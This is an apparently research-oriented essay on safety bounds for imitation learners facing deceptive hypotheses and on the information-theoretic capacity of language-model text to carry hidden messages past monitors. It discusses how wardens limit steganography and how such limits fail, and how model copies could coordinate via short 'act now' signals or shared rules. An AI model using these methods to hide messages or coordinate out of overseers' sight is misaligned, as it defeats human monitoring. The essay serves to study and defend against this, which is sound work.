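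At each step, the imitator considers only the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis is leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier hypotheses. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it. If the leading hypotheses assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability. For example, if one leading hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.2, and asks with probability 0.3.

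Suppose one leader matches the demonstrator perfectly for years and then assigns probability 1 to a harmful action. If the true hypothesis is also a leader and assigns that action probability zero, the lowest probability among the leaders is zero, so the imitator cannot take the action. It asks the demonstrator instead, and the demonstrator's choice eliminates the false hypothesis.

This protection depends on the true hypothesis remaining a leader. Cohen and colleagues prove that if its prior weight is w, it remains a leader forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a hundredth of w, that probability is at least 99 percent.

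As long as the true model is among the leaders, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. When the imitator asks, the demonstrator chooses the action, which adds a little to that probability. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. These factors multiply over a whole run, so the limit on risk depends on how much the imitator asks. If the values of θ add up to at most 10, no sequence of events becomes more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator would then have a chance below about one in 45,000.

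The theorem on asking limits the expected sum of θ³ over all time to |A|(24/w + 12)/α³, where |A| is the number of available actions. The probability of asking, θ, must therefore fall towards zero, although the total number of requests can still be infinite. With two actions, a true hypothesis of weight 1/1,000 and α a hundredth of that weight, the limit is 4.8 × 10^19. An imitator that made a billion decisions a second could ask every time for 1,500 years without exceeding it. If α stays at a hundredth of the weight, each extra bit in the description of the true hypothesis multiplies the limit by about 16.

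The paper's final theorem is that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. With the same numbers and 1,000 decisions, it guarantees that an event's probability under the imitator is below 1 percent only if the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about e^(−1.7 billion). Events the demonstrator would never cause stay impossible under the imitator, as long as the true hypothesis remains a leader.

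The method can do far better than these limits. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help about 490 times on average across 20 runs, and no client left. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this example is around 10^50. However, none of the hypotheses in the simulation was designed to wait for an opportunity.

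### The price of asking

The halving algorithm's limit grows with the logarithm of 1/w, while a cautious learner's requests can grow in proportion to 1/w. Paul Christiano gave an example in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post where Cohen presented the result. Inner alignment means ensuring that training does not select a model with a goal of its own.

In Christiano's example there are N equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. In most of these decisions, a single false hypothesis, different each time, predicts that the right action would be catastrophic. In one decision that nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses imply that a catastrophic action is right, and only the true one predicts the catastrophe. The learner always sees one hypothesis disagree with the rest, so the only safe policy is to ask every time.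 If the truth takes 40 bits to specify, the halving algorithm makes at most 40 mistakes, but safety in this example requires about a trillion requests.

In the same discussion, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a compromise for the case of two actions and a predictable demonstrator. It assumes that the harmful hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most M. The learner acts only if the hypotheses are unanimous or if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than M, so that harmful hypotheses cannot have determined the choice. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. At first, each request eliminates about half of the remaining weight, and this phase lasts about log₂(1/M) requests. After that, each request eliminates at least one hypothesis. If the learner discarded every hypothesis with weight below w at the start, this second phase lasts at most about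 M/w requests. With M = 0.01 and w = 0.0001, the total is at most about 107 requests.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of requests in the simple case, but thought M/w might well be 2^100 or more. He argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more than an effective impostor. Cohen's best guess was that the impostor should take more bits than the honest prediction alone, because it has to predict the demonstrator correctly and also decide when to stop doing so. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for instance if it first computes the subroutine and then runs it.

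This is the same disagreement as in the simplicity arguments for scheming, but here we can calculate how a small difference in description length affects the number of requests. If Carlsmith's 50 bits made the impostor hypothesis 2^50 times as likely as the true one, Kosoy's limit would be about 10^15 requests.

Cohen also doubted that false hypotheses would spread their errors over many decisions, as the hard case requires. His argument, which is not a proof, was that exhausting the demonstrator's patience would help other false hypotheses but not those already exposed by their errors. Christiano's reply, also not a proof, was that if there are a billion competent impostors and the demonstrator will answer only a billion questions, at least one impostor can find a good opportunity when the learner does not ask.

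The theorems also require the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues allow any countable set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run in linear time, but concede that no computer model of a person is likely to be exact. They hope a close approximation would be enough. They also have no general method for choosing α, which must be well below the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Christiano put that weight at probably less than 2^(−10^14) for a human.

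Cohen and colleagues suggest that training on recorded demonstrations first would raise the weight on the true hypothesis. If half of the weight is on hypotheses that predict the next action wrongly, a single observation nearly doubles the weight on the true one, so early progress is as fast as with the halving algorithm. But recordings do not help against a hypothesis that predicts perfectly until some date after the recordings end.

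Computation is a separate obstacle. The imitator has to maintain weights for all its hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids this because such calculations are intractable in complex environments. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run one leading hypothesis most of the time, so comparing M/w hypotheses would multiply the computation needed for every decision. Kosoy thought that an efficient algorithm could weigh several hypotheses at once, since a deceptive hypothesis must itself distinguish the truth from the planned lie.

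Hubinger objected that most of the danger comes from how gradient descent differs from ideal Bayesian learning. Kosoy answered that the problem exists even for an ideal learner, so solving it in that case is progress. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, later responded to six arguments that advanced imitation learners could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment.

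### When one mistake is enough

A limit of 29 mistakes does not rule out catastrophe, because the first mistake could be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor for the right action. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. They prove that if the rate of asking falls to zero over time, catastrophe becomes nearly certain in the worst case, even when the mentor would be sure to avoid it.

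The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million decisions and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 100 times. In almost every section it has to guess between two actions, so it is wrong about half a million times. Plaut and colleagues assume that similar inputs call for similar treatment, which keeps the average risk from each wrong guess to about one in 40,000. The agent's chance of survival is still only about four in a million.

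They also prove that an agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated on particular values. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to choose an action, but asks the mentor unless the input is close to an earlier one for which the mentor chose that action. As the number of decisions grows, the rate of asking falls to zero, and so does the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

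As the agent makes more decisions, its rate of asking and the limit on the extra risk of catastrophe fall more slowly if each input takes more numbers to describe. With one number per input and a billion decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 32 million times and the limit on the extra risk is about 0.1 percent. With ten numbers, it asks about 610 million times and the limit is 37 percent. Language models describe each input with thousands of numbers.

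*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change their situation and which must also do their job well. As the agent makes more decisions, its average shortfall compared with the mentor again goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. When each input consists of ten numbers, halving the guaranteed shortfall takes about 4 million times as many decisions.

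## How many hidden bits a text can carry

An answer that testers judge acceptable can also carry a hidden message. A model might leave information for another copy of itself, or for an outsider, in wording that a human reader finds unremarkable. Capacity bounds are more likely to help here than against a dormant objective, because the whole message has to fit in the text, which is far smaller than the weights that would store a dormant objective.

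### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through letters that the warden reads, and the warden will cut them off if a letter seems to contain a code. They therefore need to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P_C be the cover distribution, from which ordinary letters come, and P_S the distribution of letters with hidden messages. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between them:

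D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log2 (P_C(x)/P_S(x)).

If a letter is twice as likely under P_C as under P_S, seeing it gives one bit of evidence that the sender is innocent. Relative entropy is the average of this evidence over ordinary letters. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and Cachin calls a scheme perfectly secure when this is the case. The relative entropy between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51 percent of the time is about 0.0003 bits per toss.

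Relative entropy limits every detector, even one with unlimited computing power. A detector reduces a letter to a verdict of guilty or innocent, and no processing of the letter can increase the relative entropy. If a scheme has a relative entropy of 0.01 bits per letter, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner misses at least 2^(−0.01), or 99.3 percent, of the letters with hidden messages. A warden who accepts false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary letters catches at most about 8 percent of those with hidden messages.

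Relative entropy, D, also limits total variation distance, as El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*. If D is in nats, the distance is at most √(D/2). When D is 0.02 nats, the distance is therefore at most 0.1, and a warden who thinks both cases equally likely is right at most 55 percent of the time.

Relative entropy adds up over independent letters, so a small flaw eventually makes the sender detectable. A thousand letters at 0.01 bits each total 10 bits. If each letter contributes only weak evidence, a good test can then catch roughly 98 percent of senders with a 5 percent false alarm rate.

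### The entropy ceiling

In a perfectly secure scheme, the average number of hidden bits a text can carry is at most the entropy of ordinary text of its kind. The receiver works out the hidden message from the text and perhaps a secret key, and the text cannot supply more bits of the message than its own entropy. Perfect security means that texts with hidden messages have the same distribution as ordinary ones, so they also have the same entropy. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) derive the same limit from a general capacity formula in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*.

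If a model's replies have 1 bit of entropy per token, a 500-token reply that looks ordinary can carry at most 500 hidden bits, or about 62 characters of 8-bit text. If the reply didn't have to look ordinary, a sender with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could encode 17 bits in each token and 8,500 in the whole reply, but the reply would be gibberish. The need to look ordinary therefore reduces the capacity by 94 percent.

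The figure of 1 bit per token is an assumption, and the true value varies with the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. The nearest measured figure is the training loss of models predicting human text, which Finzi and colleagues put at about 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token in a typical case. A well-calibrated model that samples from its own unmodified probabilities should produce text with about that much entropy, which would raise the ceiling for 500 tokens to around 1,440 bits. Many models are far more predictable than this. Pang and Bai (2026) note in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* that large language models often put most of their probability on a few tokens, so many tokens carry little entropy.

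The relevant entropy also depends on what the warden knows. Cachin's model allows for outside events, such as the weather or the news, that influence ordinary letters, and calculates security given those events. For a chatbot, the main outside event is the prompt. A warden who sees the prompt should use the entropy of replies to it, which is much smaller than the entropy of replies in general.

A sender can hide more bits in a text when the detector is weak. Harmsen and Pearlman treat capacity as a property of the channel and the detector together, and without noise it depends on how many texts the detector lets through. In their example, a detector flags a string of binary digits if more than half are ones. It passes 11 of the 16 four-digit strings, so a sender who must avoid detection can still convey log2 11, or about 3.46, of a possible 4 bits. A filter that rejects half of all possible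 texts reduces capacity by only one bit per text.

This gap can be large for images. El-Arsh and colleagues calculated how much a sender could hide from the best possible detector, and their limit was far below the amounts that published hiding methods achieve. They attribute the difference to the detectors used to test those methods, which may be much weaker than the best possible one.

### Square-root growth and linear growth

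The literature contains two laws for how the safe payload grows with the length of the cover. The first is a square-root law, under which quadrupling the length only doubles the payload. The second is a linear law, under which the payload grows in proportion to the length. If both allow 100 bits in 1,000 tokens, the square-root law allows about 3,200 bits in a million tokens and the linear law allows 100,000.

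The square-root law holds when the sender's changes disturb the statistics of the cover. Suppose the sender changes a small share r of n independent elements. The relative entropy per element is zero when r is zero and cannot be negative, so for small r it grows as r². The total is then about c × n × r², where c depends on the cover and the type of change. To keep this total below a fixed limit as n grows, the sender has to shrink r in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of changes, nr, grows in proportion to √n.

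Coin tosses show the same effect. In 10,000 fair tosses, the number of heads typically varies by about 50, so a sender whose changes add 20 heads is hard to notice. With four times as many tosses, the typical variation only doubles, to about 100, so the sender can add only 40 heads at the same risk of detection.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the square root law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it, provided the sender makes the changes independently of one another. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), experiments on digital images with three hiding methods and four detectors closely matched a square root law. The exact form varies with the model, and Che, Bakshi and Jaggi point out in *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) that some versions have an extra logarithmic factor.

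If the sender can reproduce the cover distribution exactly, c is zero and the limit on r disappears. Each additional stretch of text then adds its entropy to the maximum payload, which grows in proportion to length. Proportional growth may still be possible when the sender modifies an existing cover. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* gives capacity formulas for a sender who may alter a given cover only up to a set limit, and shows that requiring perfect security does not reduce capacity in a simple binary case.

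A sender can achieve perfect security without knowing the full cover distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows this for any source in which each symbol depends on at most k earlier ones, where the sender needs to know only k. A review of the field, *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), therefore slightly overstates the requirement when it says that the sender must know the distribution. For photographs, though, neither the sender nor the warden has a perfect model of the source, and perfectly secure systems for such covers are unlikely, according to the 2009 paper on Markov covers.

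A language model that writes its own text falls under the linear law. Its cover distribution is the probabilities it calculates for each next token, and whoever runs the model can sample from them exactly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has moved from editing existing texts to generating new ones, which removes the limit on how much a sender may change.

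This applies only if the warden expects that model's usual output. A model that has to edit a person's document, or pass its text off as human, is imitating a source it cannot reproduce exactly. If its imitation differs from the source by a relative entropy of 0.001 bits per token, the difference adds up to 10 bits over 10,000 tokens, which is enough for a good test to detect it.

### How close practical schemes come

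In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn gave a computational version of Cachin's definition. It requires that no feasible test can distinguish the sender's output from ordinary samples, even if the warden chooses the hidden messages. They proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions exist. The theorem covers every source of text in which each possible next block has a probability below one half, whatever text precedes it.

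The proof requires the sender to be able to return to the same point in a conversation and draw independent continuations as often as necessary. Hopper and colleagues warn that a person could not do this, and that a real warden would exploit the failure. With a language model, an operator can do it by rerunning the model from the same context any number of times.

Under the computational definition, the limit on hidden bits is the entropy a text appears to have, which can exceed its true entropy. Most software replaces true randomness with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long sequence of digits. With a 256-bit seed, a model's reply to a known prompt has at most 256 bits of true entropy, however long it is. If the generator is secure, no feasible test can distinguish a 5,000-token reply from one sampled with true randomness. At 1 bit per token, the reply could therefore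 carry nearly 5,000 hidden bits. If the warden knows the seed, the reply can't carry any hidden bits undetected, because the warden can compute exactly what it should be.

Hopper and colleagues' schemes carry at most one hidden bit per block, even if the block has 20 bits of entropy. Later schemes use more of the entropy. Pang and Bai report that the rate of one well-known scheme, Discop, cannot exceed the min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely token. If one token has a probability of 90 percent and ten others have 1 percent each, the min-entropy is −log2 0.9, or 0.15 bits, while the entropy is 0.80 bits. A scheme with this limit would leave at least four-fifths of the capacity unused. Pang and Bai prove that their own scheme approaches the full entropy, and in tests on three language models it carried more hidden bits than seven earlier schemes did.

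Tokenization somewhat reduces the number of hidden bits a text can carry. A reader sees the letters but not the tokens the model chose, and different tokens can produce the same letters. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, give the example of "mistrust", which a model can write as one token or as "mis" followed by "trust". If the receiver guesses the wrong tokens, its predictions for every later token may differ from the sender's, and it can lose the rest of the message.

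The visible text has less entropy than the sequence of tokens behind it. The difference is the average uncertainty about the tokens that remains after reading the text. If a model writes "mistrust" as one token nine times out of ten and otherwise splits it in a fixed way, the choice between the two versions has 0.47 bits of entropy, none of which reaches the reader.

SyncPool, an earlier method, loses all the entropy within each group of tokens that a reader might confuse, while Feng and colleagues' method loses only the entropy of sequences that look identical. Their method hid over 160 percent more bits than SyncPool in English, using Llama 3, and over 25 percent more in Chinese, using Qwen 2.5, and came close to the theoretical limit in both languages. Yan and colleagues still consider it an open problem to build one scheme that leaves the distribution unchanged, recovers the hidden bits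 without error and needs little computation.

These results assume that the sender controls how the system picks each token. Pang and Bai, for example, replace the model's random sampling step and require the sender and receiver to have the same full list of probabilities. In a deployed model, the operator's software normally draws the tokens, and the network can only adjust their probabilities. If the network uses a hidden bit to shift an even choice between two words to 60–40 toward one word or the other, the chosen word conveys only 0.03 bits. To convey a full bit, the network has to make the choice certain. The proofs therefore do not establish how much a model could hide in practice without outside help, which is the question AISI asks.

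### Two ways to lower the ceiling

A warden can make the output less random by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. For Shannon's four-letter source, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the entropy from 1.75 bits to 1.19. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the entropy is zero.

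A ceiling of zero hidden bits is useful only if the warden has an honest copy of the model and all of its inputs. Only one reply is then allowed, and any other exposes the sender. If the network itself is the suspect, a low temperature may even help it, because random sampling would disturb its signal. For example, a network could use "begin" when its input mentions a certain topic and "start" when it does not. The choice has no entropy given the input, but a reader who has not seen the input can learn from it whether the topic was mentioned.

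The other way is to rewrite the text before it reaches the receiver, which adds noise. In an example from Harmsen and Pearlman, the detector limits the power of the sender's signal to c and the warden then adds random noise of power σ². If there is no other noise, the capacity is

½ log2 (1 + c/σ²)

bits per use. It is half a bit when the noise is as strong as the signal and about 0.007 bits when the noise is a hundred times stronger. Capacity approaches zero as the noise grows but never reaches it, so a patient sender with enough text can still get a message through.

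Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, measured how paraphrasing affects a scheme that hides 3 bits in each sentence. The receiver decoded 95.7 percent of sentences correctly before a language model paraphrased the text and 54.8 percent afterward. Guessing would give 12.5 percent. Shportko calculates that capacity fell from about 39 bits per kilobyte to about 14.

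More hidden information could survive paraphrasing than that calculation suggests. The formula assumes that wrong readings are spread evenly over the other possibilities, which is the worst case for the receiver. The actual errors leaned heavily towards one answer, so the receiver could have recovered more. A sender who expected paraphrasing could also choose a scheme that withstands it better. A paraphraser that turned all texts with the same meaning into the same words would remove everything hidden in the wording, but it would not remove a message hidden in the content, such as in which of several true facts the model mentions.

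Noise is more effective against parties who have not yet agreed on a secret. According to *A square root law for active wardens*, a warden who alters the text can postpone their first contact indefinitely, even if they need to send only one short message and can hide it in a text of any length. The result does not apply to parties who already share a key. Two copies of the same model might well share one, since any secret stored in the weights is in both.

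### When nobody knows the honest distribution

Cachin warned that the theory is only as good as its model of ordinary messages, called the cover distribution. Encrypted text looks like uniformly random digits, so sending it is perfectly secure if the cover distribution is also uniformly random. But no real warden would let prisoners exchange pages of random digits. The theory can be used to compare the sender's letters with a cover distribution, but not to judge whether that distribution is acceptable.

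Nobody can write down the cover distribution for photographs, but anyone with a language model's weights can calculate that model's distribution exactly. The warden still lacks the distribution of an honest model. If the model learned to hide messages during training, its probabilities already reflect that, so comparing its output with those probabilities will reveal nothing unusual.

Uncertainty of this kind can remove the protection of the square-root law. Che and colleagues study a sender who hides a signal in the noise on a line. The safe payload grows with the square root of the number of digits if the warden knows the noise level exactly, but it can grow in proportion to the number of digits if the warden knows only a range. For example, if noise flips exactly 10 percent of a million digits, the warden expects 100,000 flips, give or take 300, and would notice an extra 1,000. If the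 noise level could be anywhere from 9 to 11 percent, noise alone could cause anywhere from 90,000 to 110,000 flips, and the warden would rarely notice the extra 1,000.

*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) explains that a warden who listens when the sender is certainly silent can measure the noise, which restores the square-root law. It then proves that linear growth returns if a third party keeps changing the noise level, because earlier measurements no longer apply. For a language model, the equivalent of a silent period would be text that the warden knows to be honest. An earlier version of the model might provide some, but ordinary training also changes a model's word choices, and those changes could easily be larger than the signal.

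The warden can still limit the number of hidden bits by compressing the text with a trusted second model, because the compressed length is on average at least the entropy of the text. Suppose the trusted model, given everything the warden knows, compresses a suspect model's 500-token replies to 800 bits on average. Then those replies cannot carry more than 800 hidden bits on average, however the suspect model encodes them.

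If the operator's software picks the tokens at random, part of the 800 bits is the operator's own randomness, which cannot contain a message from the network. Suppose this part is 500 bits, as calculated from the suspect's recorded probabilities. Then at most 300 bits can come from the network itself. These include innocent differences in style between the two models and legitimate content that the trusted model failed to predict, so we cannot tell from this count how many of the 300 bits, if any, belong to a hidden message.

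The suspect's entropy alone can mislead in either direction. If a sender controls the sampling, an entropy of 1 bit per token could be all noise, all message or some of each. An honest model might have had only half a bit, with the rest added to make room for messages, and a warden who took 1 bit as normal would miss the increase. If the operator controls the sampling, low entropy might mean the model is confident or is choosing its words to send a signal.

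### A proposed bound from complexity

Shportko's paper also proposes a bound that would avoid the need for a cover distribution. It uses Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that prints a text. The theorem states that if a scheme rewrites a text M₁ as M₂ with the same meaning and a hidden payload P, then

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n),

where n is the combined length of the two texts. The last term is small for long texts, so every substantial hidden message would make the text measurably more complex. A warden could look for the increase without knowing what honest text looks like.

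The theorem is false as stated. Suppose M₁ is a string of 1,000 random bits, and the scheme overwrites half of it with a payload of 500 random bits. The result is still 1,000 bits long, so its complexity is at most about 1,000, but the theorem requires about 1,500. The gap grows with the length of the strings, so the small correction term cannot account for it.

The paper's definition of meaning does not exclude this example. Under it, two texts have the same meaning if a short program can produce either of them from a single description S. Any two texts pass this test, because S can contain both.

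The proof wrongly assumes that S can be worked out from M₂. The definition guarantees only that M₂ can be worked out from S. A later step also treats the payload as independent of S, although S determines M₂ and M₂ determines the payload. The inequality does hold if the receiver can reconstruct both the exact original text and the payload, since M₂ must then contain both, but paraphrases rarely allow this. In general, it follows only that M₂ must be at least about as complex as the payload, which is the entropy ceiling applied to a single text.

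Measuring a text's complexity cannot detect every hidden message, because texts produced by perfectly secure schemes have the same distribution as ordinary texts and therefore the same average complexity.

Shportko estimates complexity with Binoculars, a score that uses two language models to measure how surprising a text is. The argument for this substitute depends on the assumption that a language model can compress every text nearly as well as any program could. The digits of π are a counterexample, because a short program can print them but a language model predicts them little better than chance.

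In an experiment with 300 texts, the average Binoculars score of texts with hidden messages fell from 1.65 to 1.34 after paraphrasing, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference the hidden messages caused, because paraphrasing can change the score of any text, and Shportko did not compare the encoded texts with their originals or with paraphrases of the originals. The paraphrased texts also still carried about a third of the hidden capacity. Even if the hidden messages caused the whole difference, the score would be a poor test for a single text, because it fell in only 63 percent of the pairs.

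## What a few hidden bits can achieve

A warden who cannot tell which texts contain hidden messages may still know, from the entropy ceiling, the maximum number of bits those texts can carry. How far this limits harm depends on what the receiver could do without the message. A receiver who lacks a B-bit message can guess it correctly with probability 2^−B, so the message can multiply the expected harm a receiver can cause by at most 2^B, as long as harm is never negative. This maximum factor is 2 for one bit, about a thousand for ten bits, and about 10^77 for a 256-bit key.

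Suppose a 20-bit code protects a control system that allows one attempt, and an intruder who gets in would do $1 billion of damage. An intruder who guesses at random causes about $950 of damage on average, while one who has received the code causes the full $1 billion. Twenty bits could be harmless almost anywhere else, so we can't infer a limit on harm from a limit on message size unless we also know what the receiver could do with the message.

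### Messages too short for capacity to matter

Capacity is a long-run rate, so a channel with zero capacity can still deliver a short message perfectly. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives an example from computer security in which the first bit takes one unit of time to send and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 units, so the average rate falls towards zero, but the first four bits arrive without error in 15 units. A channel that delivers 100 bits at once and then only noise also has zero capacity.

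Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It combines the length of a covert message, the time it takes to send and the fidelity with which it arrives. A standard might, for instance, forbid any channel that could deliver ten bits within an hour at 90 percent fidelity.

Adding noise lowers a channel's capacity but may not stop a short message. In another example, a database accepts a change only if every user approves it. A user with low security clearance proposes changes and learns only whether each one passes. An accomplice with high clearance signals by voting for or against them. The other users add noise by rejecting some changes at random. With 13 of them each rejecting 35 percent of changes, the capacity is only about 0.002 bits per vote.

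However, no change can pass while the accomplice votes against it, so when one first passes, the low-clearance user knows with certainty that the accomplice has switched sides. This happens about 270 votes after the switch on average, and within about 810 votes 95 percent of the time. The noise also delays honest proposals. In a system of 15 honest users who reject changes at this rate, a proposer would wait about 640 votes on average for an approval.

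The shortest useful message is "act now". Suppose several copies of a model already share a plan and lack only a starting date, which is equally likely to be any of the next 1,000 days. One informed copy sends the others a daily signal that means either "wait" or "act now". Over the whole period, the signals carry log2(1,000) bits, or about ten. They raise the chance that the others start on the right day from 0.1 percent to 100 percent. A cap of a few hundred hidden bits per reply would not block these signals.

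Copies of a model may not need even that much to coordinate. They run on the same weights, so each can contain the same rule, such as to act when a certain kind of event appears in the news. They can follow this rule without exchanging messages, so a limit on the channel between them does not limit how well they coordinate. Two copies that use the same fixed rule to pick one of 1,000 websites will always pick the same one, while two independent random picks would match once in 1,000 tries on average.

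A shared plan does not contain information that only one copy has seen. If the plan depends on a password that one copy found while working, that copy has to send the password, and limits on message size apply again.

### What a bit of information lets a controller do

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what anyone can achieve with information about a system. They measure control by how far it reduces the entropy of the system's state. A blind controller acts without observing the state, while a sighted controller can base its action on an observation. Their theorem is

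ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C),

where ΔH is the reduction in entropy, X is the system's initial state, C is the controller's action and I(X; C) is the mutual information between them. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller can achieve, and *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, makes explicit that this maximum covers every possible starting distribution. Each bit of information therefore pays for at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond what the best blind strategy can do.

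For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, so its state has one bit of entropy, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch can't reduce this entropy, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. A controller that sees the switch can use that one bit of information to remove the one bit of entropy, by flipping the switch whenever it is on so that it always ends up off.

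If the controller's sensor is right only 90 percent of the time, it supplies 0.531 bits of information. The switch then ends up off 90 percent of the time, so its entropy falls by the same amount, to 0.469 bits. If the controller could force the switch off regardless of its position, it would need no information. Earplugs similarly reduce noise without detecting it, whereas noise-cancelling headphones have to detect the sound they cancel.

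The limit holds because learning C lowers the uncertainty about the state by I(X; C) on average, and once the controller has chosen an action, it can reduce the remaining uncertainty by no more than a blind controller taking the same action. Someone who does not know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does.

The theorem limits the total reduction in entropy, but a single extra bit can reduce it by more than one bit. In a game from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer picks a random 5-bit string and a player guesses it. If the guess is right, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints its own string. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible. A player who sees none of the string can reduce the output's entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees four of the five bits can reduce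 it to 2.83, and one who sees all five can reduce it to zero. The fifth bit therefore allows a further reduction of 2.83 bits, because the first four achieve so little without it.

### Entropy reduction and damage

Entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, not how good or bad it is. A controller that always turns a switch off reduces entropy by as much as one that always turns it on, whether the switch controls a desk lamp or a hospital's power supply. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but that this is not enough. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes the other part as making the outcome resemble the controller's target. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), Delvenne and Sandberg suggested in 2013 how to extend the theorem to more general measures of cost.

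The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can add, a question that bears more directly on harm. In Wentworth's version, a system receives a randomly chosen goal and tries to bring about a matching outcome. The bits of optimization measure how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. A system that can reliably produce any of 1,024 outcomes on request therefore has ten bits. Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits could add at most n bits of optimization.

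The discussion that followed produced a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a million-bit register. Anyone who enters the password can set the register to any value, and a wrong guess leaves it at zero. A system that doesn't know the password achieves about a billionth of a bit of optimization on average, but observing the password's 50 bits raises this to a million bits.

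This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. A blind system can already make the register perfectly predictable, because a failed attempt always leaves it at zero. The password lets the system choose among many possible outcomes, and entropy reduction does not measure that choice. The guessing bound also holds, since the password raises the chance of opening the lock by a factor of 2^50, but neither result limits the value of what is behind the lock.

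One participant found the counterexample artificial, since most of the world does not work like a lock. Another replied that small amounts of knowledge often have enormous effects. For example, a few bits are enough to name the right catalyst for making ammonia, and that catalyst lets industry produce fertilizer and explosives in huge quantities. The first participant answered that such facts concern the laws of nature, which apply everywhere, and that a factory still needs to know what is in each of its tanks. This distinction does little to help someone trying to limit harm, because a hidden message can contain a recipe as easily as a password.

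### Information that a reader can use

So far, the receiver has been able to use every bit it gets, but with encrypted text this depends on having the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider a message encrypted with RSA, where anyone may know the encryption key but only the owner has the decryption key. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the message from the encrypted text, so the two contain the same Shannon information. A reader with ordinary computing power and no decryption key can learn practically nothing from the encrypted text.

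To measure this difference, Xu and colleagues defined V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods available to a particular reader. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss with which a method in V can predict Y unaided, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest loss when it can also see X. The loss is −log2 of the probability that the method gave to the correct answer. The V-information that X provides about Y is

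I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose an email reveals a decision that was equally likely to be yes or no. Without the email, the best prediction gives each answer a probability of one half, which has a loss of one bit. Someone who reads the plain text can predict the answer with no loss, so the email provides one bit of V-information. For a reader who has only the encrypted email and no feasible way to decrypt it, the loss is still one bit, so the V-information is zero.

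If V contains every possible prediction method, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is more limited, the two can differ. Processing a message can never increase its mutual information with anything else, but decrypting it can increase its V-information. V-information can also be greater in one direction than in the other. For example, it is easy to predict the product of two large primes from the primes, but hard to predict the primes from the product.

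### The steganographic gap

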